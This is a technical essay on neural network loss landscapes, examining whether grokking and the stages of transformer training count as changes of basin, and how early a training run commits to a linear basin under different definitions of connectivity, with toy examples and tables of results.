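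The memorising network is not in a low-loss basin of the validation loss, so grokking takes it into a basin rather than from one basin to another. If the validation loss fell steadily along the straight line from the memorising network to the network after grokking, the rise above the worse endpoint would still be zero.

If basins are defined by low-loss paths on the training loss, the answer also depends on spikes in that loss. Spikes raise the lowest threshold at which the training run counts as a low-loss path between the two networks. Tian and colleagues' grokking run has repeated training-loss spikes, and they cite earlier work that found grokking almost exclusively near the start of such spikes.

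Spikes alone do not produce grokking, since they also occurred with the symmetric split. We could test whether they are necessary by restarting with a smaller learning rate from a checkpoint just before a spike. If the network still grokked while its training loss stayed low, including between steps, the new run would connect the memorising and generalising networks at a much lower threshold.

If a basin is a region that training is unlikely to leave, whether a region counts as a basin also depends on the length of the run. If almost every run groks between epochs 20,000 and 50,000, the memorising network is in a separate basin over the first 10,000 epochs but not over 100,000.

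## Are the stages of transformer training changes of basin?

In grokking, the training loss is already low when the network's behaviour changes, but many other transitions lower the loss. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) used estimates of the LLC to divide the training of two small transformers into stages. They present this as suggestive evidence that degeneracy and development are linked, and they call the periods stages rather than basins.

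### Ten stages in two transformers

The first model is a language model with about 3 million parameters and two attention layers. It learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in ordinary text. The second has about 50,000 parameters and learns linear regression from examples in its input. Each sequence contains pairs (x, y) from a new random linear function, with some noise in y, and the model predicts y for each x. Because the function changes with every sequence, the model can't memorise it and must infer it from earlier pairs, an ability known as in-context learning.

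Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC at many checkpoints, smoothed the curve and looked for plateaus, where the estimate briefly stops changing. Each plateau is a boundary between stages, so the changes happen within the stages rather than at the boundaries. The table covers the language model (LM) and the regression model (LR).

| Stage | Last step | Change in test loss | Change in LLC estimate | What develops |
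|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predictions from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Use of word position; common sequences of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing significant found |
| LR1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | The best guess without context, which is zero |
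| LR2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | In-context learning |
| LR3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Worse predictions for unusually large inputs |
| LR4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Further loss of robustness; many weights shrink to zero |
| LR5 | 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | Nothing significant found |

An induction head is an attention head that helps a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. The language model splits the surname "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". At each position, a previous-token head in the first layer records the preceding token, so the position of "urs" contains the information that "D" came before it. When "D" appears again, the induction head in the second layer attends to that position and makes "urs" more likely. The two kinds of head form one circuit, which developed over LM3 and LM4. But the heads had already begun to share information channels in LM2, before their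 attention patterns or the model's outputs showed any sign of the circuit.

### Stages in which the LLC falls

In most of these stages, the loss falls and the LLC estimate rises, which is the trade-off in the free-energy formula nL + λ log n. In LM3, LR3 and LR4, both fall. The later region then has the lower free energy at every sample size n, at least to leading order, so the posterior would not switch from the earlier region to the later one at any n. The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis therefore can't explain these stages unless smaller terms, such as the prior, create a switch. Hoogland and colleagues say that current theories of neural network development do not account for them.

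The regression model's layer-normalisation modules multiply each coordinate of the internal signal by a learned weight. In LR3 and LR4, many of these weights went to zero in the last such module, and the model's prediction came to depend on only a handful of coordinates. Many other weights then had little effect on the output. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this caused part of the fall in the LLC. For LM3, they suggest only that interaction between heads may be involved.

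A small example shows how such a collapse could lower the LLC without a change of basin. Suppose a layer-normalisation weight c multiplies a coordinate that then passes through k outgoing weights, and the best prediction ignores this coordinate. The loss is

L = c²(u₁² + … + u_k²)

If c = 1 and every u is zero, the loss curves in k directions and the LLC is k/2. If c = 0 and u₁ = 1, the loss curves in one direction and the LLC is ½. With k = 10, the LLC is 5 at the first minimum and ½ at the second, though both compute the same function. A zero-loss path through the origin joins them, and the loss on the straight line between them never exceeds 1/16.

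### What a change in the LLC leaves open

The LLC is defined only at a local minimum, and checkpoints in the middle of training are usually not at one. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that it is surprising that the estimator works there, since the sampler might be expected to move towards lower loss. In their experiments, the estimates were stable when the pull back towards the checkpoint was strong enough. They leave the reason open, but suggest that the estimate may describe a different landscape, one in which the current checkpoint is a critical point. In that case, comparing two checkpoints would mean comparing points in two different landscapes.

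The LLC estimate is also hard to separate from the loss. With the sampler settings given for the language model, the estimate is about 21.7 times the average rise in loss under noise. The estimate rose by 8.62 over LM4, so noise raised the loss by about 0.40 more at the end of the stage than at the start. The network's own loss fell by 0.40 over the same stage, so the loss of its noisy copies hardly changed. Apparently the noise cancelled the model's improvement in LM4. In LM2, it cancelled about 1.04 of a 1.22 improvement in loss. A rising estimate may therefore show only that the network has learned something that noise can destroy, wherever the network is in the landscape.

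As with grokking, changes in curvature can move the LLC estimate while the true LLC stays the same. Layer-normalisation weights that came close to zero without reaching it could lower the estimate in this way. Hoogland and colleagues compared the estimate with the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalue. These moved in the opposite direction to the estimate for parts of training, and they showed only one of the four boundaries. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the estimate only tracks total curvature. But a few very sharp directions dominate both Hessian measures, so they reflect little of the curvature in the many gentler directions that affect the sampler.

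A boundary in the LLC curve does not mean that anything sudden happened. LR2, the stage in which in-context learning appears, lasts 39,000 steps. Only four of the eight boundaries are peaks or troughs. At the other four, the estimate changes more slowly for a while and then continues in the same direction, so finding them depends on the smoothing, the time scale and the tolerance for calling a slope flat.

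A sudden drop in loss can also follow gradual internal change. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) found that attention patterns in transformers improve during a plateau, before the loss drops, and that intervening on attention changes how long the plateau lasts. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) reports that the test loss of GPT-2-style models trained on an artificial grammar falls in clear stages, which probes link to new internal representations. Neither finding requires the network to move from one basin to another.

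The stages are unlikely to be accidents of a single run. Hoogland and colleagues repeated the training with five seeds, which changed the initial weights and data order. All five language models went through LM1 to LM4, although LM5 split into two stages in three of them. All five regression models went through LR1 to LR5. But different runs can pass through similar regions in separate parts of parameter space.

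### Plateaus in a grid world

The case for distinct regions is stronger when the network stays near each one for a while. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* reports this in a convolutional network, not a transformer, that learns to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. The loss here is the regret, the difference between the best possible expected reward and that of the network's current policy. There are only 14,520 possible states, so the researchers could calculate the regret exactly.

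In training with cheese often in the top-left corner, the regret stayed roughly constant for long periods, with rapid drops between them. The policy on each plateau was easy to describe:

| Phase | Policy | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move up or left with equal probability | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| 2 | Head for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
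| 3 | Head straight for the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The figures come from 25 independent runs, and the standard deviation measures how much the runs differed. Estimates are easier to interpret on a plateau than while the loss is falling, because a network on a plateau is probably near a critical point. That point could still be a saddle, where the LLC is undefined.

The researchers identified phases by comparing the network's action probabilities with those of each ideal policy. Phases are therefore defined by behaviour, so two runs in phase 2 could have very different weights. Under some training settings, the network reached phase 3 without passing through phase 2. In every run, the LLC estimate gradually declined during phase 3 while the policy and the regret barely changed. The researchers attribute the decline to a simpler representation of the same policy. If each substantial change in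 the LLC counted as a new basin, a network could change basin without any visible change in its behaviour.

### The influence of training examples

Another way to check whether a stage is real is to ask when particular training examples matter most. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, measure the influence of one example on another by how their losses vary together under the posterior. If the posterior is split between two regions U and V, with probabilities π and 1 − π, the covariance of the losses of examples i and j contains the extra term

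π(1 − π)(μ_i,U − μ_i,V)(μ_j,U − μ_j,V)

where μ_i,U is the average loss on example i in region U. If both examples have a loss of 2 in U and 1 in V, this term is 0.25 when the posterior is evenly split, 0.09 when it is split 90 to 10, and zero when it is all in one region. Influence should therefore peak during a transition, most strongly for the examples on which the two regions differ most.

Lee and colleagues tested this on a two-layer linear network that learns the features of animals and plants. It first separates animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. A training example's influence peaked as the network learned each distinction, and could change sign. The dog example helped the network learn about sparrows while it was separating animals from plants, but hurt once it was separating mammals from birds. Retraining without individual examples gave a similar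 pattern, and briefly removing an example did the most damage around the time its influence peaked.

They then trained a language model with 14 million parameters and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. The influence between repeated parts of different sequences rose sharply as induction heads formed, while the influence between non-repeated parts did not.

These estimates use the same kind of sampler as the LLC, so they are not fully independent evidence, but a retraining experiment by Lee and colleagues is. They trained copies of a 3-million-parameter transformer from the same initial weights and on the same data order, and multiplied the loss on repeated patterns by four for 500 steps at different times. When they did this early, induction heads formed later or did not form properly. When they started at step 4,000 or 5,000, while the influence measure was changing rapidly, the heads formed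 sooner. The exact timing may not generalise beyond this initialisation, but the experiment is good evidence that there is a period in which the model is ready to learn induction.

Even so, a peak in influence does not require two basins. The landscape (ab − 1)² is the smallest version of Lee and colleagues' linear network. Gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps, started at (0.001, 0.001), takes 2.9 units of time to lower the loss from 1 to 0.81, then only 1.1 to lower it from 0.81 to 0.01. Raising the target from 1 to 1.01 raises the network's output by 0.037 halfway through the transition, but by only 0.01 at the end. Influence therefore peaks during the drop, although the weights move in a straight line from near the saddle to (1, 1) and the loss falls all the way.

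### The same stages under the path-based definitions

On that straight line, the peak loss minus the mean endpoint loss is 0.5, the peak excess over a linear interpolation between the endpoint losses is 0.13, and the rise above the worse endpoint is zero. The choice of formula matters just as much for real stages. Whatever the landscape looks like, the first formula would give a barrier of at least half the drop in loss, which is 0.61 for LM2 and 0.20 for LM4.

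No one appears to have published measurements of the loss along straight lines across the stage boundaries that Hoogland and colleagues found, with or without matching the hidden units and heads. Matching heads may not change much. Hoogland and colleagues could follow the same two first-layer heads and the same two second-layer heads as they became the induction circuit, which suggests that heads do not swap roles within a run. This inference is based on a few heads in one small model and does not cover the coordinates inside each head.

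If paths can curve, the training run itself connects the checkpoints, as long as the loss never rises above its starting level, including between steps. With the threshold set to the loss at the end of LM2, all later checkpoints of the language model would then lie in one connected region. But that threshold is 0.92 above the final loss, so the region may contain many networks without induction heads. In the regression model, the loss falls by only about 0.15 after LR2, so the same argument connects its later stages at a much stricter threshold.

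| Transition | Straight line, with or without matching | Any low-loss path | LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM4, induction heads form | Not measured | Probably the same basin, at a loose threshold | Measured; rises by 8.62 |
| LR4, layer-normalisation weights collapse | Not measured | Probably the same basin, at a stricter threshold | Measured; falls by 44.1 |
| Grid world, phase 1 to phase 2 | Not measured | Probably the same basin, at the regret of phase 1 | Measured; mean rises from 28.4 to 126 |
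| Grid world, phase 2 to phase 3 | Not measured | Probably the same basin, at the regret of phase 2 | Measured; mean rises from 126 to 329 |

The answers in the third column are inferences from the falling loss or regret, not results of a path search.

LR4 would be the best stage to test first. Its endpoints differ in loss by only 0.05, so the three barrier formulas can differ by at most that much. The LLC estimate also changes more in LR4 than in any other late stage. A barrier well above 0.05 would mean the two checkpoints are in different linear basins, at least before matching. If the loss stayed low along the line between them, the LLC estimate would have fallen by 44 without the network leaving its linear basin.

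## Can a network commit to a basin early and still change late?

A network can change substantially without leaving its linear basin, so a late transition does not by itself contradict the claim that training determines the basin early.

### What early commitment claims

Early commitment is a claim about what would have happened with different randomness. Save a run's full training state at step k, make two copies, and train both to step T with independent data orders. The run has committed by step k if

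P[B(θ_T, θ′_T) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

where B is the barrier on the straight line between the finished siblings, ε is the barrier we are willing to ignore, and δ allows for a few unlucky pairs. Nothing in this condition compares the checkpoint θ_k with the finished networks. The checkpoint can have a much higher loss than they do and compute a completely different function.

On the loss landscape (ab − 1)², gradient descent can almost settle on one of the two curves of minima before the loss visibly drops. A run from (0.001, 0.001) ends at (1, 1), but a push of just over 0.0014 in the worst direction at the start would send it to the other curve. By the time the run reaches (0.1, 0.1), the push has to be a hundred times larger, although the loss has fallen only from 1.00 to 0.98.

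Siblings can go through a late transition together and end up in the same basin. Suppose we fork a run at step 1,000, both siblings grok near step 20,000, and no barrier separates them afterwards. The run had then committed to a basin by step 1,000, and the later transition is no evidence against this. A barrier between the siblings after both had grokked would be evidence that the run had not committed by step 1,000. If, in that case, siblings forked at step 25,000 reliably ended up connected, the basin was settled between the two forks, and the transition would be an obvious candidate for the cause.

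Siblings should be compared at the same stage of behaviour. If one has grokked and the other has not, a barrier between them may reflect a difference in timing rather than in where they will end up.

### A test on the grokking plateau

The experiments in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* come close to this test. In one task, a small network decides whether two numbers have the same parity. At hundreds of points on the plateau before grokking, the researchers copied the full training state, raised or lowered the weight decay for 500 epochs, then returned it to its original value and continued training the copy.

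In the example run, the network fitted every training example by epoch 375 but reached 95% test accuracy only at about epoch 9,625. When weight decay was changed in a copy of the run early on the plateau, a test-loss barrier often separated the copy from the original after both had grokked. The barrier fell rapidly towards zero for changes made at around epochs 5,000 to 5,500, when test accuracy was still at chance and grokking was about 4,000 epochs away. With later changes, extra weight decay still brought grokking forward and reduced weight decay delayed it, but the copy and the original ended up linearly connected.

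This is good evidence that a network can commit to a linear basin of the test loss well before its behaviour changes. It also counts against any general rule that commitment happens in the first few per cent of training, since this run did not commit until about halfway. The time of commitment depends on the disturbance, and stronger changes in weight decay still produced barriers later in training.

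Copies disturbed later also have less time to move away. To check whether this mattered, the researchers compared disturbances made only 500 epochs apart and followed the copies for several thousand epochs. After the earlier disturbance, the copies' updates clearly departed from the original run's, but after the later one they largely overlapped. A remaining limitation is that the parity runs were unusual, since only 105 of 1,000 candidates had a long enough plateau and a sharp enough transition. The researchers used 30 of these.

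### The butterfly effect

Kwok and colleagues measured how large a disturbance a training run can absorb at different times. They disturbed one of two copies of a network once, then trained both on identical batches. They measured the disturbance's size relative to the network's weights at initialisation. Some disturbances followed the gradient of a random batch, like an extra training step, and others were random noise. The table shows their results for gradient disturbances to a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps.

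| Time of the disturbance | Size | Barrier in training loss at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | 0.01% | Large |
| Initialisation | A single weight | Still present |
| 0.5% of training, or step 125 | 0.01% | Much smaller |
| After 50% of training | Less than 10% | None |
| After 50% of training | 10% | Present |

The change to a single weight was much smaller than the rounding differences that hardware introduces. At initialisation, random noise also produced high barriers, so the direction of the disturbance mattered little. Later, direction mattered more, and random noise affected the network less than a step along a gradient did.

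A falling learning rate could make any network look more stable, because smaller steps give two copies less chance to separate. Having less training left could do the same. Neither can explain the early gain in stability here, because at step 125 the learning rate was still rising and almost all of training remained. Both could have contributed to the slower gains later in training, which makes those gains harder to interpret.

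A single disturbance is also an easier test than the sibling test, which applies independent noise for the rest of training. Kwok and colleagues found that the barriers from a single disturbance were a lower bound on those from the sibling test. A run could therefore pass the single-disturbance test at a given step and still fail the sibling test from the same step.

Copies of a network can end up far apart even when no barrier appears between them. Kwok and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on CIFAR-100, fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, and disturbed one copy at the start of fine-tuning. A disturbance of 0.001% left the finished copies 39.4 apart in parameter space, and one a thousand times larger left them 40.4 apart. The barrier was zero to two decimal places in both cases, so the network had committed to a linear basin but could still end at different points within it.

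Commitment to a basin also depends on the loss. Fine-tuning on a new task changes the landscape, so a network that is stable on the old task may be less stable on the new one. The effect of longer pretraining varied, but some language and image models became less stable. After fine-tuning, an image transformer with an extra round of ImageNet training had barriers about ten times higher than a model of the same size without it.

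The effect of weight decay on stability is unclear. Kwok and colleagues write in their main text that weight decay reduces stability, but in an appendix that it slightly increases stability, particularly just after initialisation. This makes it hard to apply their results to grokking, where weight decay is often important.

### What alignment does to the result

Kwok and colleagues used weight matching to reorder the hidden units of the ResNet-20s so that the copies lined up, but this did not lower the barriers at all. They infer that the early disturbances led the copies to learn different functions, rather than only changing which hidden units store which features. The outputs of the networks' last hidden block support this, since they differed more between copies with higher barriers.

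This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because weight matching can miss a good ordering. Kwok and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that weight matching usually lowers the barrier between independently initialised networks at least somewhat, so its complete failure here is informative. For the transformers, the algorithm returned only the original ordering, so those results are little evidence of whether a better one exists.

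Yunis found that linearly connected siblings share some of the directions that their weight matrices amplify most. A later experiment suggests that early training affects whether they share these directions. He added random disturbances during training, long before the directions had settled. As the disturbances grew, the final barrier between siblings rose and they stopped sharing the directions. This is stronger evidence than the original correlation that connectivity and shared directions are linked, although a large disturbance could break both independently.

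### Sensitivity in the middle of language-model training

Stability does not always increase steadily. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 77 million parameters for 5,000 steps. They slightly disturbed copies of it at ten checkpoints, then trained each copy and its original on identical batches. They followed two of the checkpoints for longer, and after another 1,000 steps, copies disturbed at step 2,000 disagreed with the original about the most likely next token at about 27% of positions, compared with 1–1.5% for copies disturbed at step 4,000. The average loss on held-out text differed by at most 0.06 in both cases.

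In two further runs, the checkpoints that the researchers rated most sensitive were at steps 1,500 and 3,500 (30% and 70% of the way through training). But much of the pattern may come from the learning rate. Across the ten checkpoints of the first run, the learning rate had a correlation of 0.98 with how far the copies' updates separated, compared with 0.64 for the researchers' sensitivity score.

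Liu and colleagues measured disagreement between the copies, not the loss barrier between them. Networks in one linear basin can disagree on many individual predictions, so these results don't show that the copies reached different basins. Measuring the loss on the line between the copies would show whether the language model was still uncommitted at step 2,000.

Disturbing the optimiser's running averages of past gradients, instead of the weights, had about the same effect. Two runs with identical weights can therefore diverge, so the definition of early commitment refers to the full training state, and a fork should copy the optimiser's state along with the weights.

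### Which definitions imply which

The experiments above measured loss barriers along straight lines between networks, except for the language-model study, which did not measure barriers. To show what their results imply for the other definitions, the table uses a loss threshold of 0.1, which no connecting line or path may exceed. All the networks in the table have zero loss. "Aligned" means that the loss along the straight line stays within the threshold after some reordering of hidden units.

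| If two networks have | Must they also have | Answer | Reason or counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| A low straight line | A low-loss path | Yes | A straight line is a path |
| A low straight line | A low aligned line | Yes | Leaving the units in place is one of the allowed orderings |
| A low straight line | Equal λ | No | (0, 1) and (1, 0) on a²b⁴: the loss peaks at 0.022, but λ is ½ and ¼ |
| A low aligned line | A low straight line or path | No | The two orderings of the absolute-value network: every path reaches at least ½ |
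| A low-loss path | A low straight or aligned line | No | (2, ½) and (½, 2) on (ab − 1)²: the line peaks at 0.316, and a single hidden unit has no other ordering |
| A low-loss path | Equal λ | No | The same pair on a²b⁴ |
| Equal λ | Any of these connections | No | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) on (ab − 1)²: every path reaches at least 1 |

The two hidden units in the absolute-value network cannot exchange roles without raising the mean squared error to at least ½. One unit responds to positive inputs and the other to negative ones, so each unit's incoming weight has to change sign. When the first weight reaches zero, the other unit can respond to only one of the two training inputs. The network then outputs 0 for the other input, whose target is 1. A third hidden unit would make the exchange possible without this error by taking over each unit's role while that unit's weight changed sign.

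These implications hold only if the threshold is the same throughout. If two networks each have a loss of 2.0 and the loss is constant along the line between them, there is no barrier, but neither network is in a basin at a threshold of 0.1.

The definitions also behave differently as tests. The last row of the next table adds the noise-based definition, for a fixed number of training steps.

| Definition | Transitive? | Unaffected by rescaling one network's ReLU units? | Can an experiment refute it for a given pair? |
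|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | No | No | Yes, with one high point on the line |
| Straight line after reordering | No | No | Only by checking every ordering |
| Any low-loss path | Yes | Yes, if the loss does not penalise weight size | Not by a failed search; it takes a proof about all paths |
| Equal λ | Yes | Yes, under the same condition | Only if the difference is larger than the estimation error |
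| Noisy training can get from one to the other | No | No | Only statistically, with many repeated runs |

The noise-based relation isn't transitive because a run might use all the allowed steps to get from A to B and need as many again to reach C. It need not be symmetric either, since noise can favour one direction. Rescaling matters because it changes the curvatures, and *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* points out that SGD responds to the actual Hessian, whether or not the function stays the same.

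### Early commitment under the other definitions

Let k_line, k_aligned and k_path be the earliest steps from which siblings reliably end up connected under each definition, at one threshold. Because a low straight line guarantees the other two connections,

k_aligned ≤ k_line and k_path ≤ k_line

Evidence that siblings are linearly connected at a given threshold therefore supports early commitment under all three definitions. Kwok and colleagues found barriers after early disturbances, but these show only that the networks had not yet committed in the straight-line sense. The networks could already have committed in either of the other senses.

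If a curved low-loss path is enough to put two networks in the same basin, the claim may be true from the first step. Kwok and colleagues leave curved paths out of their study partly because earlier work suggests that they connect most or all minima. If they do, siblings share a basin no matter when the run forks, and "early commitment" does not describe any event in training. Tian and colleagues conjecture that the low-loss region for modular addition is connected, which would have the same consequence, since any two siblings that grok to a low enough loss would both end up in that region. They caution against confusing this kind of connection with linear connectivity.

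Kwok and colleagues did not measure λ in the butterfly experiments, so their results give no evidence about it. Sibling runs could have different values of λ even if the loss stays low along the line between them, and runs from unrelated initialisations could have the same value. Equal λ at the end of two sibling runs would therefore be weak evidence that some outcome was already settled when they forked.

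A network probably commits to a basin later under the noise-based definition than under the straight-line one, because curvature barriers still appear between siblings that forked too late to have loss barriers between them. No one has measured how often siblings cross these curvature barriers, so the size of the delay is unknown.

### Choosing a definition for a purpose

The straight line between two networks is the natural test for averaging their weights because the average lies on it, while a curved path can miss the average. Networks from independent runs usually need to be aligned first, and alignment has limits. Kiss and colleagues note that the original demonstration of weight matching covered only networks with layer normalisation that were 16 to 32 times wider than usual. Later work extended it to networks with batch normalisation and networks without normalisation. To average three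 or more networks, researchers should also test the region between them.

An entropic barrier need not prevent averaging. Di Carlo and colleagues suggest that averaging may combine networks that noisy training would rarely move between, and so produce weights that training alone would not easily find.

Measuring the barrier on the straight line between two models has the best evidence as a way to predict shared behaviour. That evidence comes from language models that Juneja and colleagues clustered by barrier. A model's cluster partway through fine-tuning helped predict its final strategy, at least for models well inside a cluster. But behaviour can vary within a basin. On the line between two models that relied on word overlap, the loss on the diagnostic sentences was much lower than at either end, although accuracy did not consistently improve. It's also unclear how much barriers add to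 plain distance between weights. Distance behaved similarly to barriers in Juneja and colleagues' clustering, but Kwok and colleagues found little or no correlation between the two in their own fine-tuned BERT models. Where a diagnostic test exists, running it is more direct than measuring barriers or distance.

Researchers need to train repeatedly with the optimiser, batch size and number of steps they care about to judge whether training can get from one network to another. Training may not follow a low-loss path between the two networks even if one exists. If the loss is high along the straight line between them, training may still get across by following a curve.

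λ is better than any test of connection for comparing complexity, because it measures how degenerate each solution is and does not require the networks to be near each other. The comparison is most informative when both networks are near a minimum, have similar losses and are measured with the same sampler settings. Equal λ values are no reason to average the two networks or to expect them to make the same mistakes.
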